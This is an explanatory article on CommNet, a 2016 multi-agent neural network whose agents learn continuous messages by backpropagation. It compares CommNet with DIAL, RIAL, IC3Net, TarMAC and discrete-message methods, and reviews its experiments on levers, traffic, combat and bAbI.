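# CommNet (2016): agents that learn to communicate through backpropagation

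## How CommNet lets agents learn what to say

CommNet, short for Communication Neural Net, is a neural network design in which several cooperating agents learn how to act and what to tell each other at the same time. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, presented it at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. An agent here is a decision-maker, such as a simulated car or a fighter in a team game, that receives its own view of the environment and chooses actions. The agents in CommNet send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. Training settles that. (Researchers later gave such messages the name "neuralese".)

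Agents need messages because each sees only part of the environment, a condition called partial observability. Two cars nearing the same crossing from different streets, each with a view of a few metres, would both drive better if each had the other's position. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) argue in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none observes the full state.

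For a long time, people mostly designed message formats by hand. KQML, a language for communication between programs, came out of a US defence research effort in the early 1990s. Each of its message types stood for an operation on another program's store of knowledge or goals. People can read such messages easily, but according to *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), hand-written rules are brittle and scale badly, while learned messages adapt to the task but are harder to interpret. A few systems had learned their messages before 2016. Foerster and colleagues mention one from 2008, in which agents learned the content of a message in a small predator-prey game, and another that evolved its protocol. These methods searched for a good protocol by trying many, so the tasks had to stay small.

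CommNet replaces most of that search with backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network. A network is a long chain of simple calculations whose constants, the parameters, start out random. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output and computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires calculations that respond smoothly to small changes. A continuous message, one made of real numbers, meets this requirement, so it can be part of the chain.

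### The model step by step

Suppose there are J agents. Each runs a copy of the same network module with the same parameters, so the copies differ only in what they take in. An encoder, for most tasks a single layer, turns agent j's view s_j into a hidden state h_j(0), the vector in which that copy holds what it has computed so far. Then come K communication steps. In each step the module f combines agent j's hidden state with an incoming message c_j and puts out a new hidden state, and agent j's next message is the average of everyone else's new hidden states:

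```
h_j(i+1) = f( h_j(i), c_j(i) )

c_j(i+1) = ( sum of h_k(i+1) over all agents k except j ) / (J − 1)
```

The index i numbers the steps. The module's parameters may differ from step to step, but all agents share the same parameters at each step. In the first step c_j is normally all zeros, since no agent has sent anything yet. Each agent sends its entire hidden state rather than composing a separate message, and the receiving module has to learn which parts of the average are useful.

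After the last step, a decoder, also a single layer, scores each available action. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples agent j's action from them.

In the simplest case f multiplies the hidden state by a matrix H and the message by a matrix C, adds the two, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. If one stacks all the agents' hidden states into a single long vector h, a communication step becomes h(i+1) = σ(T h(i)), with

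```
      |    H       C/(J−1)   C/(J−1)   ...  |
T  =  | C/(J−1)       H      C/(J−1)   ...  |
      | C/(J−1)    C/(J−1)      H      ...  |
      |   ...        ...       ...     ...  |
```

The only learned parts of T are the blocks H and C. Adding an agent adds a row and a column of these same blocks but no new parameters, so agents can join or leave during a run. Dividing by J − 1 keeps messages on the same scale as the number of agents changes. With a plain sum, going from three agents to ten could make the incoming vector four and a half times as large, and the module would receive inputs of a magnitude that never occurred in training.

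The order of the agents does not matter either. If agents 2 and 3 swap places, their outputs swap places and nothing else changes, a property called permutation equivariance. As a result, two agents with identical views end up with identical hidden states and so with identical action probabilities. If they need to act differently, the input has to distinguish them, and in several of the tasks it includes an ID number for each agent.

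Setting C to zero leaves only H on the diagonal of T. This gives the independent controller, which has the same agents without communication and is the natural baseline for measuring what the channel adds. Replacing T with an ordinary dense matrix gives a fully connected controller. With five agents and hidden states of 100 numbers, a dense layer has 250,000 weights to learn, compared with CommNet's 20,000, and it works only for five agents in a fixed order.

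Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe some variants. Each agent can average only over other agents within a certain range, so the links change as agents move. A skip connection feeds h_j(0) into every later step, which keeps the agent's original view available after several rounds of communication. In the recurrent version, time steps replace communication steps, so agents exchange vectors once per move and each agent's hidden state carries over to the next move as memory.

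### How an error reaches the sender

Take two agents and shrink every vector to a single number. Agent 1 sees a signal s, either +1 or −1. Agent 2 sees nothing and has to put out a number that matches s. Agent 1's encoder multiplies the signal by a weight u, so its message is u·s. Agent 2 multiplies the message by a weight C, and its output is y = C·u·s. Let the error be E = ½(y − s)², and start from u = 0.2, C = 0.5 and s = 1. Then y is 0.1, far too low, and the chain rule gives:

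```
dE/dy          =  y − s               =  −0.9
dE/d(message)  =  dE/dy · C           =  −0.45
dE/du          =  dE/d(message) · s   =  −0.45
dE/dC          =  dE/dy · u·s         =  −0.18
```

The −0.45 on the second line, computed from agent 2's error, means that a slightly larger message from agent 1 would have reduced that error. A training step of size 0.5 moves u to 0.425 and C to 0.59, which raises y to 0.25. Agent 1 now sends a stronger signal, and agent 2 responds to it more strongly. With s = −1, the step would have changed each weight by the same amount in the same direction, so the two cases reinforce each other. If both weights had started at exactly zero, both derivatives would have been zero and the weights would never have changed, which is one reason to start from random values.

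If agent 1 instead sends a discrete message, one of two symbols drawn with a probability that depends on its hidden state, a tiny change in that probability nearly always leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally flips it. Because the message can't change by a small amount, the chain of derivatives stops at the receiver. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which appeared half a year after CommNet, gets around this by replacing the sampled symbol during training with a smooth approximation whose sharpness depends on a "temperature". Lowering the temperature brings the approximation closer to a real symbol but makes the gradients more erratic.

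CommNet has the same difficulty at its output end, because the agents' moves are themselves random draws from a list, and in most tasks the environment returns only rewards for the team as a whole. There the authors use a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled actions more likely when the reward that followed was better than expected. After each episode they change the parameters θ by

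```
Δθ = Σ_t [ ∂ log p(a(t) | s(t), θ)/∂θ · ( R(t) − b(s(t), θ) )

           − α · ∂/∂θ ( R(t) − b(s(t), θ) )² ]
```

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the moves the agents made at time t, and R(t) is the total reward from t to the end of the episode. The baseline b is a forecast of R(t), which the same network produces through an extra output. The first line makes those moves more likely if R(t) is higher than b, and less likely if it is lower. The second line trains the forecast. Its weight α sets the balance between the two aims and was 0.03 in all experiments.

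Agents therefore need trial and error only for their moves. The logarithm of p is a smooth function of every hidden state, so backpropagation carries the signal from there through the averages and into the senders' encoders, as in the two-agent example. When the training data contain the right answer, an ordinary error like E replaces the policy gradient. The method does not solve credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action or message earned a shared reward. The factor R(t) − b is the same for every agent, including one that did nothing useful in that episode, so these errors in credit have to average out over many episodes.

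### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues at Oxford posted their paper within days of CommNet in May 2016. Their agents can exchange any information during training, but afterwards they can communicate only through a discrete channel of limited capacity. The paper compares two methods for this setting, isolating the effect of sending gradients through the channel.

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message as another action. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each option and the agent usually takes the option with the highest estimate. RIAL keeps separate estimates for moves and messages. An agent learns that a message was worth sending only if the receiver happens to interpret it correctly and act on it, and a reward follows.

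Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) also picks moves by Q-learning, but during training it connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input. The message is then a real number m, and derivatives pass back through the connection. To prepare the networks for the discrete channel, the training program adds random noise to m and applies a logistic function, which squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The function is steep near zero and flat far from it, so noise changes the output much more when m is near zero. The networks therefore learn to send strongly positive or strongly negative values. After training, DIAL sends a 1 if m is above zero and a 0 otherwise, which loses little information. Without the noise, messages in one task clustered around the middle of the range, and Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

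Their small example shows why RIAL can struggle to learn. Agent 1 sees a random bit and can send one bit. Agent 2 sees another random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the two random bits and the action add up to an even or odd number. Until agent 2 learns to use the message, every action earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so either message is worth zero on average to the sender, and RIAL has nothing to learn from. DIAL sends back a derivative that depends on what agent 2 saw and did in each case, so the contributions no longer cancel, provided agent 2's network responds to the message at all.

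DIAL also did better than RIAL in larger tests. One was based on a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light switch. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch, and they go free once one of them correctly announces that all have been in the room. With four prisoners, a single agent has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was faster when the agents shared parameters. With four, RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four single bits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

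Gradients can pass through a vector of real numbers, unlike a discrete symbol, and the vector can hold far more information. When CommNet beats a version of itself with discrete symbols, either advantage could be the reason. But DIAL and RIAL work under the same limit on bits when in use, so DIAL's lead over RIAL is good evidence that the gradient matters by itself, at least in small games with two to four agents.

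| | RIAL | DIAL | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in training | discrete symbol | noisy real numbers | vector of real numbers |
| Message in use | discrete symbol | bits | vector of real numbers |
| What shapes the message | the sender's own reward estimates | gradients from the receiver | gradients from all receivers |
| Learning of moves | Q-learning | Q-learning | policy gradient |
| When a message takes effect | next time step | next time step | before the move, over K steps |

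Some later surveys describe DIAL and RIAL, from Foerster's group, as successors to CommNet. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) counts them among the "subsequent" methods for which CommNet laid the foundation, and Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, says Foerster's group refined CommNet's idea. The dates rule this out, and the CommNet paper and the DIAL and RIAL paper don't cite each other. The only work by Foerster's group that the CommNet paper cites is an earlier one on riddles, from February 2016. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, present the three methods side by side, which is consistent with the dates and citations.

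### Many agents or one network?

Sukhbaatar and colleagues write their controller as a single function that maps all the agents' views to all their actions. They assume full cooperation, with every agent receiving the same reward regardless of its contribution, and argue that it then makes no difference whether we think of each agent as having its own controller or as part of a larger model. This seems right for training, because each update changes a single set of parameters and no agent has separate interests that treating them as one model would hide.

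CommNet's design is less obviously right when the agents are robots or cars with separate computers. In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, one reviewer's main concern was synchronisation, because each agent needs the messages of all the others before it can compute its next hidden state. The reviewer considered this an important restriction in practice. Another asked why anyone would want many agents if a central controller that saw all observations did better. A third considered CommNet little more than a classical network with shared parameters.

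*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019), which presents a competing design, later offered a reply to the first objection. It describes CommNet as centralised in both training and use, but adds that CommNet could in principle run in a decentralised way, since each agent needs only its own state and the average of the incoming messages. (Its comparison table lists CommNet as having decentralised execution.) The arithmetic supports this, because a relay that makes no decisions could add up all the hidden states and broadcast the total, and each agent could then subtract its own vector and divide by J − 1. But this only addresses where the computing happens, while the reviewer's complaint was about waiting. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two issues, noting that copies of the network can act separately but communication with all agents has to be instantaneous. When agents communicate several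 times before each move, the slowest link delays all of them at every exchange.

The recurrent variant eases this, because a vector sent at one move can arrive in time for the next. DIAL also delivers messages in time for the next move, and *ACCNet* (2017) criticizes it for this delay, since with several agents acting at once the situation may have changed by the time a message arrives. A designer therefore has to choose between having agents wait for current messages and letting them act on outdated ones.

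CommNet's matrix T is a special case of a dense matrix, so a fully connected central controller with the same inputs could in principle compute everything that a CommNet layer of the same size computes. Yet the fully connected controller did worse in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' tests. The reviewer who called the model classical found this puzzling and guessed that the dense network had too many parameters to optimise well, which is consistent with its 250,000 weights against CommNet's 20,000. If so, CommNet is best thought of as a central controller with a very restrictive structure, which makes it easier to train and lets its owner split it into identical pieces. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017) objects that such a symmetric network cannot handle different types of agent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues believed that theirs could, but left that to future work.

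## What the experiments showed

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) reports results on four tasks: a coordination game with levers, a traffic junction, a team battle and questions about short stories. It compares CommNet on each task with an independent controller, whose agents don't communicate. For the traffic and battle tasks, it also reports results for a fully connected controller and a version of CommNet that sends discrete symbols.

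### The lever game

In each round, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers at the same time. The team's score is the number of different levers pulled, divided by five. Each agent sees only its own ID number, so it doesn't know which four others are playing.

The researchers trained the network in two ways. In the supervised version, each agent received the right answer based on the sorted IDs: lowest ID to the first lever, next lowest to the second, and so on. In the reinforcement version, the agents received only the team's score. CommNet reached 0.99 with supervision and 0.94 with reinforcement, while the independent controller got 0.59 both times. A score of 0.94 means an average of about three missed levers over ten rounds.

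The 0.59 is oddly low, because random play would score higher. If all five agents choose at random, each lever stays unpulled with probability 0.8^5, so the average score is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula. A team that cannot communicate can hardly do better, according to a further calculation that is in neither paper. Since the game picks the IDs at random, such a team can only decide how to divide the 500 IDs among the levers, and the best division gives each lever 100. That yields 0.674, slightly above random play because the same ID never occurs twice in a round.

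So the baseline did worse than agents choosing at random. It must have favoured some levers over others, since even a team choosing evenly among only four levers would average 0.61. Li and colleagues ran the game with pools of 20 and 100 agents, and their silent agents scored close to random play. CommNet should therefore be compared with the random score of 0.67 rather than the baseline's 0.59. It still scores much higher, and no silent policy can match it, so this is the CommNet paper's clearest evidence that the messages carry useful information. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) includes a smaller version of the game with three levers and ten IDs, in which a CommNet network trained by Q-learning pulled the levers in the right order more than 95% of the time.

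It may seem strange that an average can tell an agent its place in a ranking. Suppose there are three agents with IDs 2, 5 and 7, and each sends a vector whose entry b is 1 if its ID is below b and 0 otherwise. Each receiver looks at the entry for its own ID in the average of the other two vectors, and multiplies by J − 1, here 2, to turn the average back into a count:

```
entry b            1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
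agent 2 sends      0   0   1   1   1   1   1   1
agent 5 sends      0   0   0   0   0   1   1   1
agent 7 sends      0   0   0   0   0   0   0   1

agent 2, entry 2:  (0 + 0)/2 = 0      times 2 = 0 lower IDs   lever 1
agent 5, entry 5:  (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5    times 2 = 1 lower ID    lever 2
agent 7, entry 7:  (1 + 1)/2 = 1      times 2 = 2 lower IDs   lever 3
```

One exchange is enough, and the agents don't need to know who sent each message. This scheme is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the trained network works this way. The scheme would need vectors with about 500 entries to handle 500 IDs, but CommNet's vectors in this task had 128, so the trained network must use a more compact method.

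### The traffic junction

Cars enter a four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid, at most ten at a time, and each follows one of three routes. At every step a car either advances one cell or brakes. The agent driving it sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it but can exchange messages with every other car. When two cars occupy the same cell, the team loses 10 points and the simulation continues. To discourage traffic jams, the team also loses points for each car at every step, equal to 0.01 times the number of steps since that car arrived. A car that stayed on the grid for a whole 40-step episode would lose the team about 8 points, less than the penalty for a crash. An episode with any collision counts as a failure.

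The authors started training with light traffic and increased it gradually. Each model went through about 8.6 million episodes, and they repeated the training five times from different random starting values. They tried three kinds of module. The MLP is a plain network with no memory, which goes through two communication steps before each move. The RNN and the LSTM carry their hidden states over from one move to the next, and the LSTM has extra parts that help it retain information for longer. The failure rates, in per cent, are means over the five training runs with their standard deviations:

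| Module | Independent controller | Fully connected | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| RNN | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

Messages lowered the failure rate with every module. The MLP had the largest drop, from 20.6% to 2.2%, but the silent MLP's results varied so much between runs that one or two bad runs may account for part of it. The LSTM's drop, from 9.4% to 1.6%, is more convincing. The LSTM's memory alone roughly halved the silent team's failure rate, and messages removed most of the remaining failures. In the recurrent versions, messages take effect one move late, but the LSTM version had the lowest failure rate of all, so the delay can't have done much harm at this junction.

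CommNet's advantage grew as the cars' field of vision narrowed. With no vision, its cars still got through about 90% of episodes without a collision. Some of the coordination came from a fixed right of way for cars coming from the left, which never yielded to the others. Cars that couldn't communicate could learn the same rule, but they would have to see each other in time to apply it.

On an easier junction of two one-way roads, CommNet cut failures from 15.8% to 0.3%. The benefit was much smaller on the harder version, which had four connected junctions and up to 20 cars. There the silent RNN failed 26.9% of the time and CommNet 22.5%, or 21.1% when each car heard only from those nearby. CommNet's lead of 4.4 points could easily be chance, because the spread between runs gives it a standard error of almost 4. The local version's lead of 5.8 points is somewhat better supported but still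 uncertain.

### The battle

In the combat task two teams of five fight on a 15 × 15 grid. An agent can move one cell, attack a particular enemy within the surrounding 3 × 3 cells, or do nothing, and after attacking it has to wait one step before it can attack again. Three hits kill. The opponents are bots with a fixed rule: attack the nearest enemy in range, otherwise walk towards the nearest visible one. The bots share their vision, so what one sees all see, while each learning agent sees only the cells next to it. The team loses a point for a defeat or a draw, plus a tenth of a point for each health point the enemy has left. These are the percentages of battles won:

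| Module | Independent controller | Fully connected | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 17.7 ± 7.1 | 29.1 ± 6.7 | 44.5 ± 13.4 |
| RNN | 37.3 ± 4.6 | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 33.4 ± 9.4 | 44.4 ± 11.9 |
| LSTM | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 19.6 ± 4.2 | 46.4 ± 0.7 | 49.5 ± 12.6 |

CommNet has the highest average with every module, but its results also vary the most. With the LSTM it won 49.5% of battles, against 44.3% without messages, but that gap is smaller than its standard error because the standard deviation over five runs was 12.6. Some runs probably found a good protocol, while others found none or a harmful one. The best support for communication in this task comes from a variation in which agents could see 5 × 5 cells, where CommNet with the MLP won 73.0 ± 0.7% of battles and the team without messages won 60.5 ± 2.1%. The MLP version also won more often with teams of three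 (51.0% against 29.2%) and ten (45.4% against 30.5%), but those results also varied widely.

Battle games may not be a good test of communication. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, left out a popular benchmark based on the game StarCraft because silent agents can solve many of its scenarios by watching what happens around them. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the messages help. The researchers kept the traffic junction, where a car that can't see around the corner needs messages to know what is there.

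### Questions about stories

The fourth task, bAbI, is a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, each meant to require a different sort of reasoning. Sukhbaatar and colleagues assigned one agent to each sentence of a story, sent the question to every agent as its first incoming message, and added up the agents' final hidden states to produce one answer. They used supervised training, since the right answers are known.

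CommNet's mean error was 7.1%, compared with 15.2% without communication between the sentences. It failed 3 of the 20 tasks, meaning its error was above 5%, while the version without communication failed 9. An ordinary LSTM reading the story had an error of 36.4%. Two specialised models did better than CommNet. MemN2N, designed for reasoning over long stories, had an error of 4.2%, and DMN+ had 2.8%.

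The averages hide large differences between tasks. Communication between sentences reduced the error from 69.0% to 3.2% on task 2, which requires combining two facts from the story. On task 3, which requires three facts, it made almost no difference, with an error of 69.5% without communication and 68.3% with it. MemN2N had an error of 2.1% on that task, so it was solvable at the time. On task 17, about the relative positions of objects, the error rose from 4.0% to 15.1% with communication. The authors don't explain either result. For task 3, two communication steps may be too few to link three sentences that depend on each other, but they did not report a test with more steps.

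### How strong were the baselines?

Only the bAbI comparison includes models from other papers, and one of these, MemN2N, was earlier work by the same three authors with Jason Weston. In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, two of the four reviewers objected to the lack of outside comparisons. One found it strange that the authors provided no baseline other than their own system on the remaining tasks, and wanted a comparison with a central controller that sees everything and decides for every agent. Another said it was hard to tell how difficult the tasks were without earlier methods for comparison. That reviewer raised the paper's scores after reading the authors' response, which is not included in the published reviews.

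The fully connected controller should have been a strong centralized baseline, since it could in principle match the silent team by ignoring the other agents' views. In combat it did far worse than the silent team with all three modules. With the RNN, it won 2.9% of battles, while the silent team won 37.3%. At the junction it beat the silent team with the MLP and the LSTM but failed almost twice as often with the RNN. These results suggest that training failed to make the controller work, so beating it is weak evidence of the value of CommNet's channel. One reviewer asked for a dense version that shared parameters between agents, as CommNet does, but the paper has no such comparison. Without a well-trained central controller, we can't tell how much of the possible improvement CommNet's channel delivers in the traffic and combat tasks. This doesn't matter in the lever game, where CommNet nearly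 reaches the perfect score of 1.

### Do messages have to be continuous?

Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude from their four tasks that CommNet outperforms discrete communication, but they report a discrete version for only two, traffic and combat. The discrete version's average result was worse than CommNet's in every comparison, most clearly at the ordinary junction with the MLP, where it failed 15.8% of the time and CommNet failed 2.2%.

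The discrete version differed from CommNet in more than the type of message. At each communication step, an agent drew one symbol from a fixed list, and a logical OR merged the symbols for the receivers. An agent could therefore learn that somebody had sent symbol 4, but not how many agents had. An average of real-valued vectors keeps such counts, which the ranking example depends on. The authors also trained the choice of symbols by policy gradient, as if each symbol were another move, while CommNet's messages received gradients directly from the agents that used them. Any of these differences could explain the result. In combat, the discrete MLP won less often than the MLP without communication, although its agents could have learned to ignore the symbols. This hints at trouble in training, but the difference could be due to chance.

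Foerster and colleagues had already shown, by comparing DIAL with RIAL, that the training signal matters when both methods end up sending bits. Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, added real-valued messages to the comparison, which came closer to separating the effect of the training signal from that of the message type. Their method sends gradients through a discrete channel using random offsets that sender and receiver both know. Suppose the channel can carry only four levels, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the sender's number is 0.40. If the offset is 0.11, the sender adds it to get 0.51 and transmits the nearest level, 0.625. The receiver subtracts the offset and reads 0.515. With an offset of 0.06, the nearest level would be 0.375 and the reading 0.315. Over all possible offsets, the reading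 equals the sender's number plus an error that doesn't depend on that number. Backpropagation can therefore treat the channel as if it carried real numbers with added noise, with a derivative of exactly 1.

Freed and colleagues first tested this on two agents that had to find their goals on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent could see the other's goal but not its own. Discrete 40-bit messages trained with gradients worked nearly as well as real-valued messages and far better than 40-bit messages trained by reinforcement learning. In a second task, the agents had to search for goals they could see only at close range. Reinforcement-trained messages largely failed, and real-valued messages did better than gradient-trained discrete ones, whose training got stuck in a poorer solution. Freed and colleagues suspect that 16 levels per number were too coarse.

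Li and colleagues improved the discrete messages in a different way. Their agents don't draw a symbol at random but always send the one with the highest score, which makes training more stable. No gradient gets from the receiver through that choice, so shortcuts in the network have to make up for it. They compared real-valued vectors with single symbols and with strings of bits:

- In the lever game, continuous messages scored highest. Strings of 32 bits came next, and single symbols from a list were not far behind.
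- In a hunting game with four predators, 32-bit strings matched continuous messages, and every discrete version clearly beat silence.
- With three simulated walking robots carrying a package together, single symbols did about as well as continuous messages, while bit strings did worse and deteriorated as they got longer.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues let each receiver learn how much weight to give each sender. When they instead weighted all senders equally, as CommNet does, performance in the hunting game dropped much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones. The discrete baseline from 2016 also merged all symbols without regard to the sender, and this alone may have put it at a disadvantage.

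How well discrete messages work also depends on the method used to pass gradients through them. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) compared five such methods. One of them, the straight-through estimator, sends real bits in the forward pass and computes gradients as if no rounding had taken place. It was the only method to reach the top score in a game where five agents had to determine whether they all held the same number between 0 and 255. When the channel flipped bits at random, however, it failed to learn a useful code, while the other four methods succeeded. A different method in 2016 could have changed how far the discrete version fell behind.

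The most recent large comparison uses the traffic junction. In a later version of Freed's method, agents also learn how many bits to use for each message. Kapoor and colleagues extended that version to handle any real number, not just those between 0 and 1, and built it into several existing systems, including IC3Net, an extension of CommNet. They compared each system with its original version, which sends 32-bit numbers. With ten cars, the discrete versions used at least ten times fewer bits, and none of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. With 20 cars, IC3Net's success rate rose by 6% in relative terms with less than a thirtieth of the bits, while TarMAC's fell by about 6%. Most of the precision in a vector of real numbers therefore seems unnecessary for this task. But a roughly rounded number is still very different from a word in a small vocabulary, so these results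 support using fewer bits more than they support using symbols.

Continuous messages can even be less reliable than discrete ones. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), the two reached about the same accuracy on a comparison task, but training collapsed in 5 of 20 runs with continuous messages and in none of 20 with discrete ones. CommNet's results support training messages with gradients from their receivers, but they are much weaker evidence for preferring real numbers to symbols when both kinds of message are trained that way.

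## Where averaging every message fails, and what replaced it

CommNet's agents share one reward, broadcast their hidden states at every step and receive a plain average of what the others sent. These choices keep the model simple, but each causes problems in some tasks. Most later designs still train messages by backpropagation but change one or more of these choices.

### Shared rewards and compulsory broadcasting

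A shared reward makes credit assignment hard. If two of ten cars collide, CommNet's training discourages what all ten did. Compulsory broadcasting does no harm among partners, but in a competition it gives information to rivals.

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, addressed both problems with IC3Net. (Sukhbaatar was also the first author of the CommNet paper.) IC3Net adds a gate g to each agent, which a small extra network sets to 1 or 0 on the basis of the agent's hidden state. The incoming message becomes

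```
c_j = C · ( sum of g_k · h_k over all agents k except j ) / (J − 1)
```

so an agent whose gate is 0 contributes nothing. The gate is a discrete choice, so a policy gradient trains it as if it were another move. IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward. At the traffic junction, a car loses points only for its own collisions and its own time on the road.

The gate learns when to communicate. Singh and colleagues tested it in a game where hunters with a narrow field of vision search for a stationary prey. The prey runs the same network and could broadcast its position, but it learned to stay silent. When each hunter's reward grew with the number of hunters at the prey, the hunters broadcast almost all the time. When they had to divide the reward, they communicated mainly before reaching the prey.

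At the traffic junction, however, IC3Net's gains over CommNet must come from its individual rewards, because the researchers fixed its gate open there. Each car could see only its own cell. CommNet got through 93.0% of episodes without a collision on the easy level, 54.3% on the medium level (the ordinary junction used in 2016) and 50.2% on the hard level, which had four connected junctions. IC3Net scored 93.0%, 89.3% and 72.4%. On the hard level, silent agents with a shared reward reached 47.0%, so CommNet's messages helped very little there. Silent agents with individual rewards scored only 35.0%, so only the combination of messages and individual rewards worked well.

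Results in the hunting game were similar. With ten hunters on a 20 × 20 grid and a limit of 80 steps, CommNet took 76.5 steps on average, IC3Net took 52.4, and a version with individual rewards and the gate fixed open took 50.2. The gate is therefore useful mainly when some of the listeners are rivals.

In one task, CommNet did worse than agents that couldn't communicate. Ten units in the game StarCraft had to find an enemy unit on a 50 × 50 map within 60 steps. CommNet succeeded in 9.2% of episodes, compared with 18.0% for silent agents trained on the same shared reward and 64.2% for IC3Net. Singh and colleagues noticed that CommNet's agents tended to gather at one point and explore from there, which is a slow way to search the map. Silent agents can't easily find each other, so they spread out. Agents trained on a shared reward also can't tell how much their own searching helped.

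This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits results from a combat task where staying together helps. CommNet won 88.0% of those battles, about as many as IC3Net, while silent agents with a shared reward won 51.8%. The evidence that communication did harm comes from a single map, since on a larger 75 × 75 map CommNet found the enemy in 2.1% of episodes and the silent agents in 1.0%.

### Nearly the same message for everyone

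Any two CommNet agents receive almost the same average, since each agent's average leaves out only its own vector. In a team of 20, any two agents' averages share 18 of their 19 vectors. Agents can still use the average differently, because each combines it with its own hidden state. But a sender with different messages for a firefighter and a bomb disposal expert has to fit both into one vector, which CommNet then averages with the other senders' vectors.

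TarMAC, the competing design by Das and colleagues, replaces the average with attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on both sender and receiver. Each agent broadcasts a signature of 16 numbers, which describes whom the message is for, and a value of 32 numbers, which is the message itself. Each receiver computes a query, also of 16 numbers, from its hidden state. The weight of a message depends on how well its signature matches the query:

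```
score of sender i for receiver j   =  (query_j · signature_i) / √d
weights                            =  softmax of the scores
incoming message of j              =  sum of weight_i × value_i
```

Here d is the length of the signature. Suppose d is 4, so that √d is 2, and the receiver is looking for something blue and has the query (0, 4, 0, 0). If we ignore the weight it gives to its own message, three teammates might get these weights:

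```
sender       signature       score    TarMAC's weight    CommNet's weight
on red       (2, 0, 0, 0)      0           0.02               0.33
on blue      (0, 2, 0, 0)      4           0.96               0.33
on green     (0, 0, 2, 0)      0           0.02               0.33
```

The network learns from the task's reward what to encode in signatures and queries. In a test where agents searched a picture for coloured shapes, Das and colleagues saw an agent looking for blue turn its attention to a teammate just as the teammate passed over blue.

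On the hard traffic level, Das and colleagues list a success rate of 97.1% for TarMAC and 78.9% for CommNet. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they appear to have copied CommNet's scores rather than run it again. Its scores of 99.7% on the easy level and 78.9% on the hard one are exactly 100 minus the failure rates in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, and the error margins match too. The hard score belongs to the variant in which cars heard only from those nearby. The training methods also differed: TarMAC used an additional network, called a critic, which sees all agents' hidden states and actions during training and estimates how good the actions were. Silent agents did about equally well in both papers (74.1% and 73.1%), which suggests that the critic alone adds little. Most of TarMAC's lead comes from a second round of messages before each move,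 since it scored 84.6% with only one round.

Das and colleagues also compared TarMAC with a version of itself that averages the messages, which is cleaner evidence because everything else stays the same. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Task for four agents | No communication | Plain average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 30 × 30, all look for red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Shapes, 50 × 50, all look for red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
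| Shapes, 50 × 50, different colours | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Finding a fireplace in a simulated 3D house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

In the shapes task, attention made no difference when all agents had the same goal and added 3.4 points when their goals differed. We would expect this if attention helps by sending different information to different agents. But the 3.4-point gain is about the size of its standard error, and attention also gained 4.6 points in the house task, where all agents had the same goal. The gain over plain averaging is probably real but much smaller than the 18 points in the traffic table.

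On the hard traffic level, a one-number value worked almost as well as a 64-number value, and a second round of communication helped far more than longer messages. Das and colleagues suggest that different ranges of one real number can stand for all the meanings the cars need. The signature, which stayed the same size, also carries information.

Attention still needs a gate, because its weights are never exactly zero and a rival would otherwise receive a little of every message. Das and colleagues therefore kept IC3Net's gate and replaced only its averaging with attention. In the hunting game on the 20 × 20 grid, this lowered the average number of steps from 52.4 to 41.7, and a second round of messages lowered it to 35.6.

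### Agents that cannot be told apart

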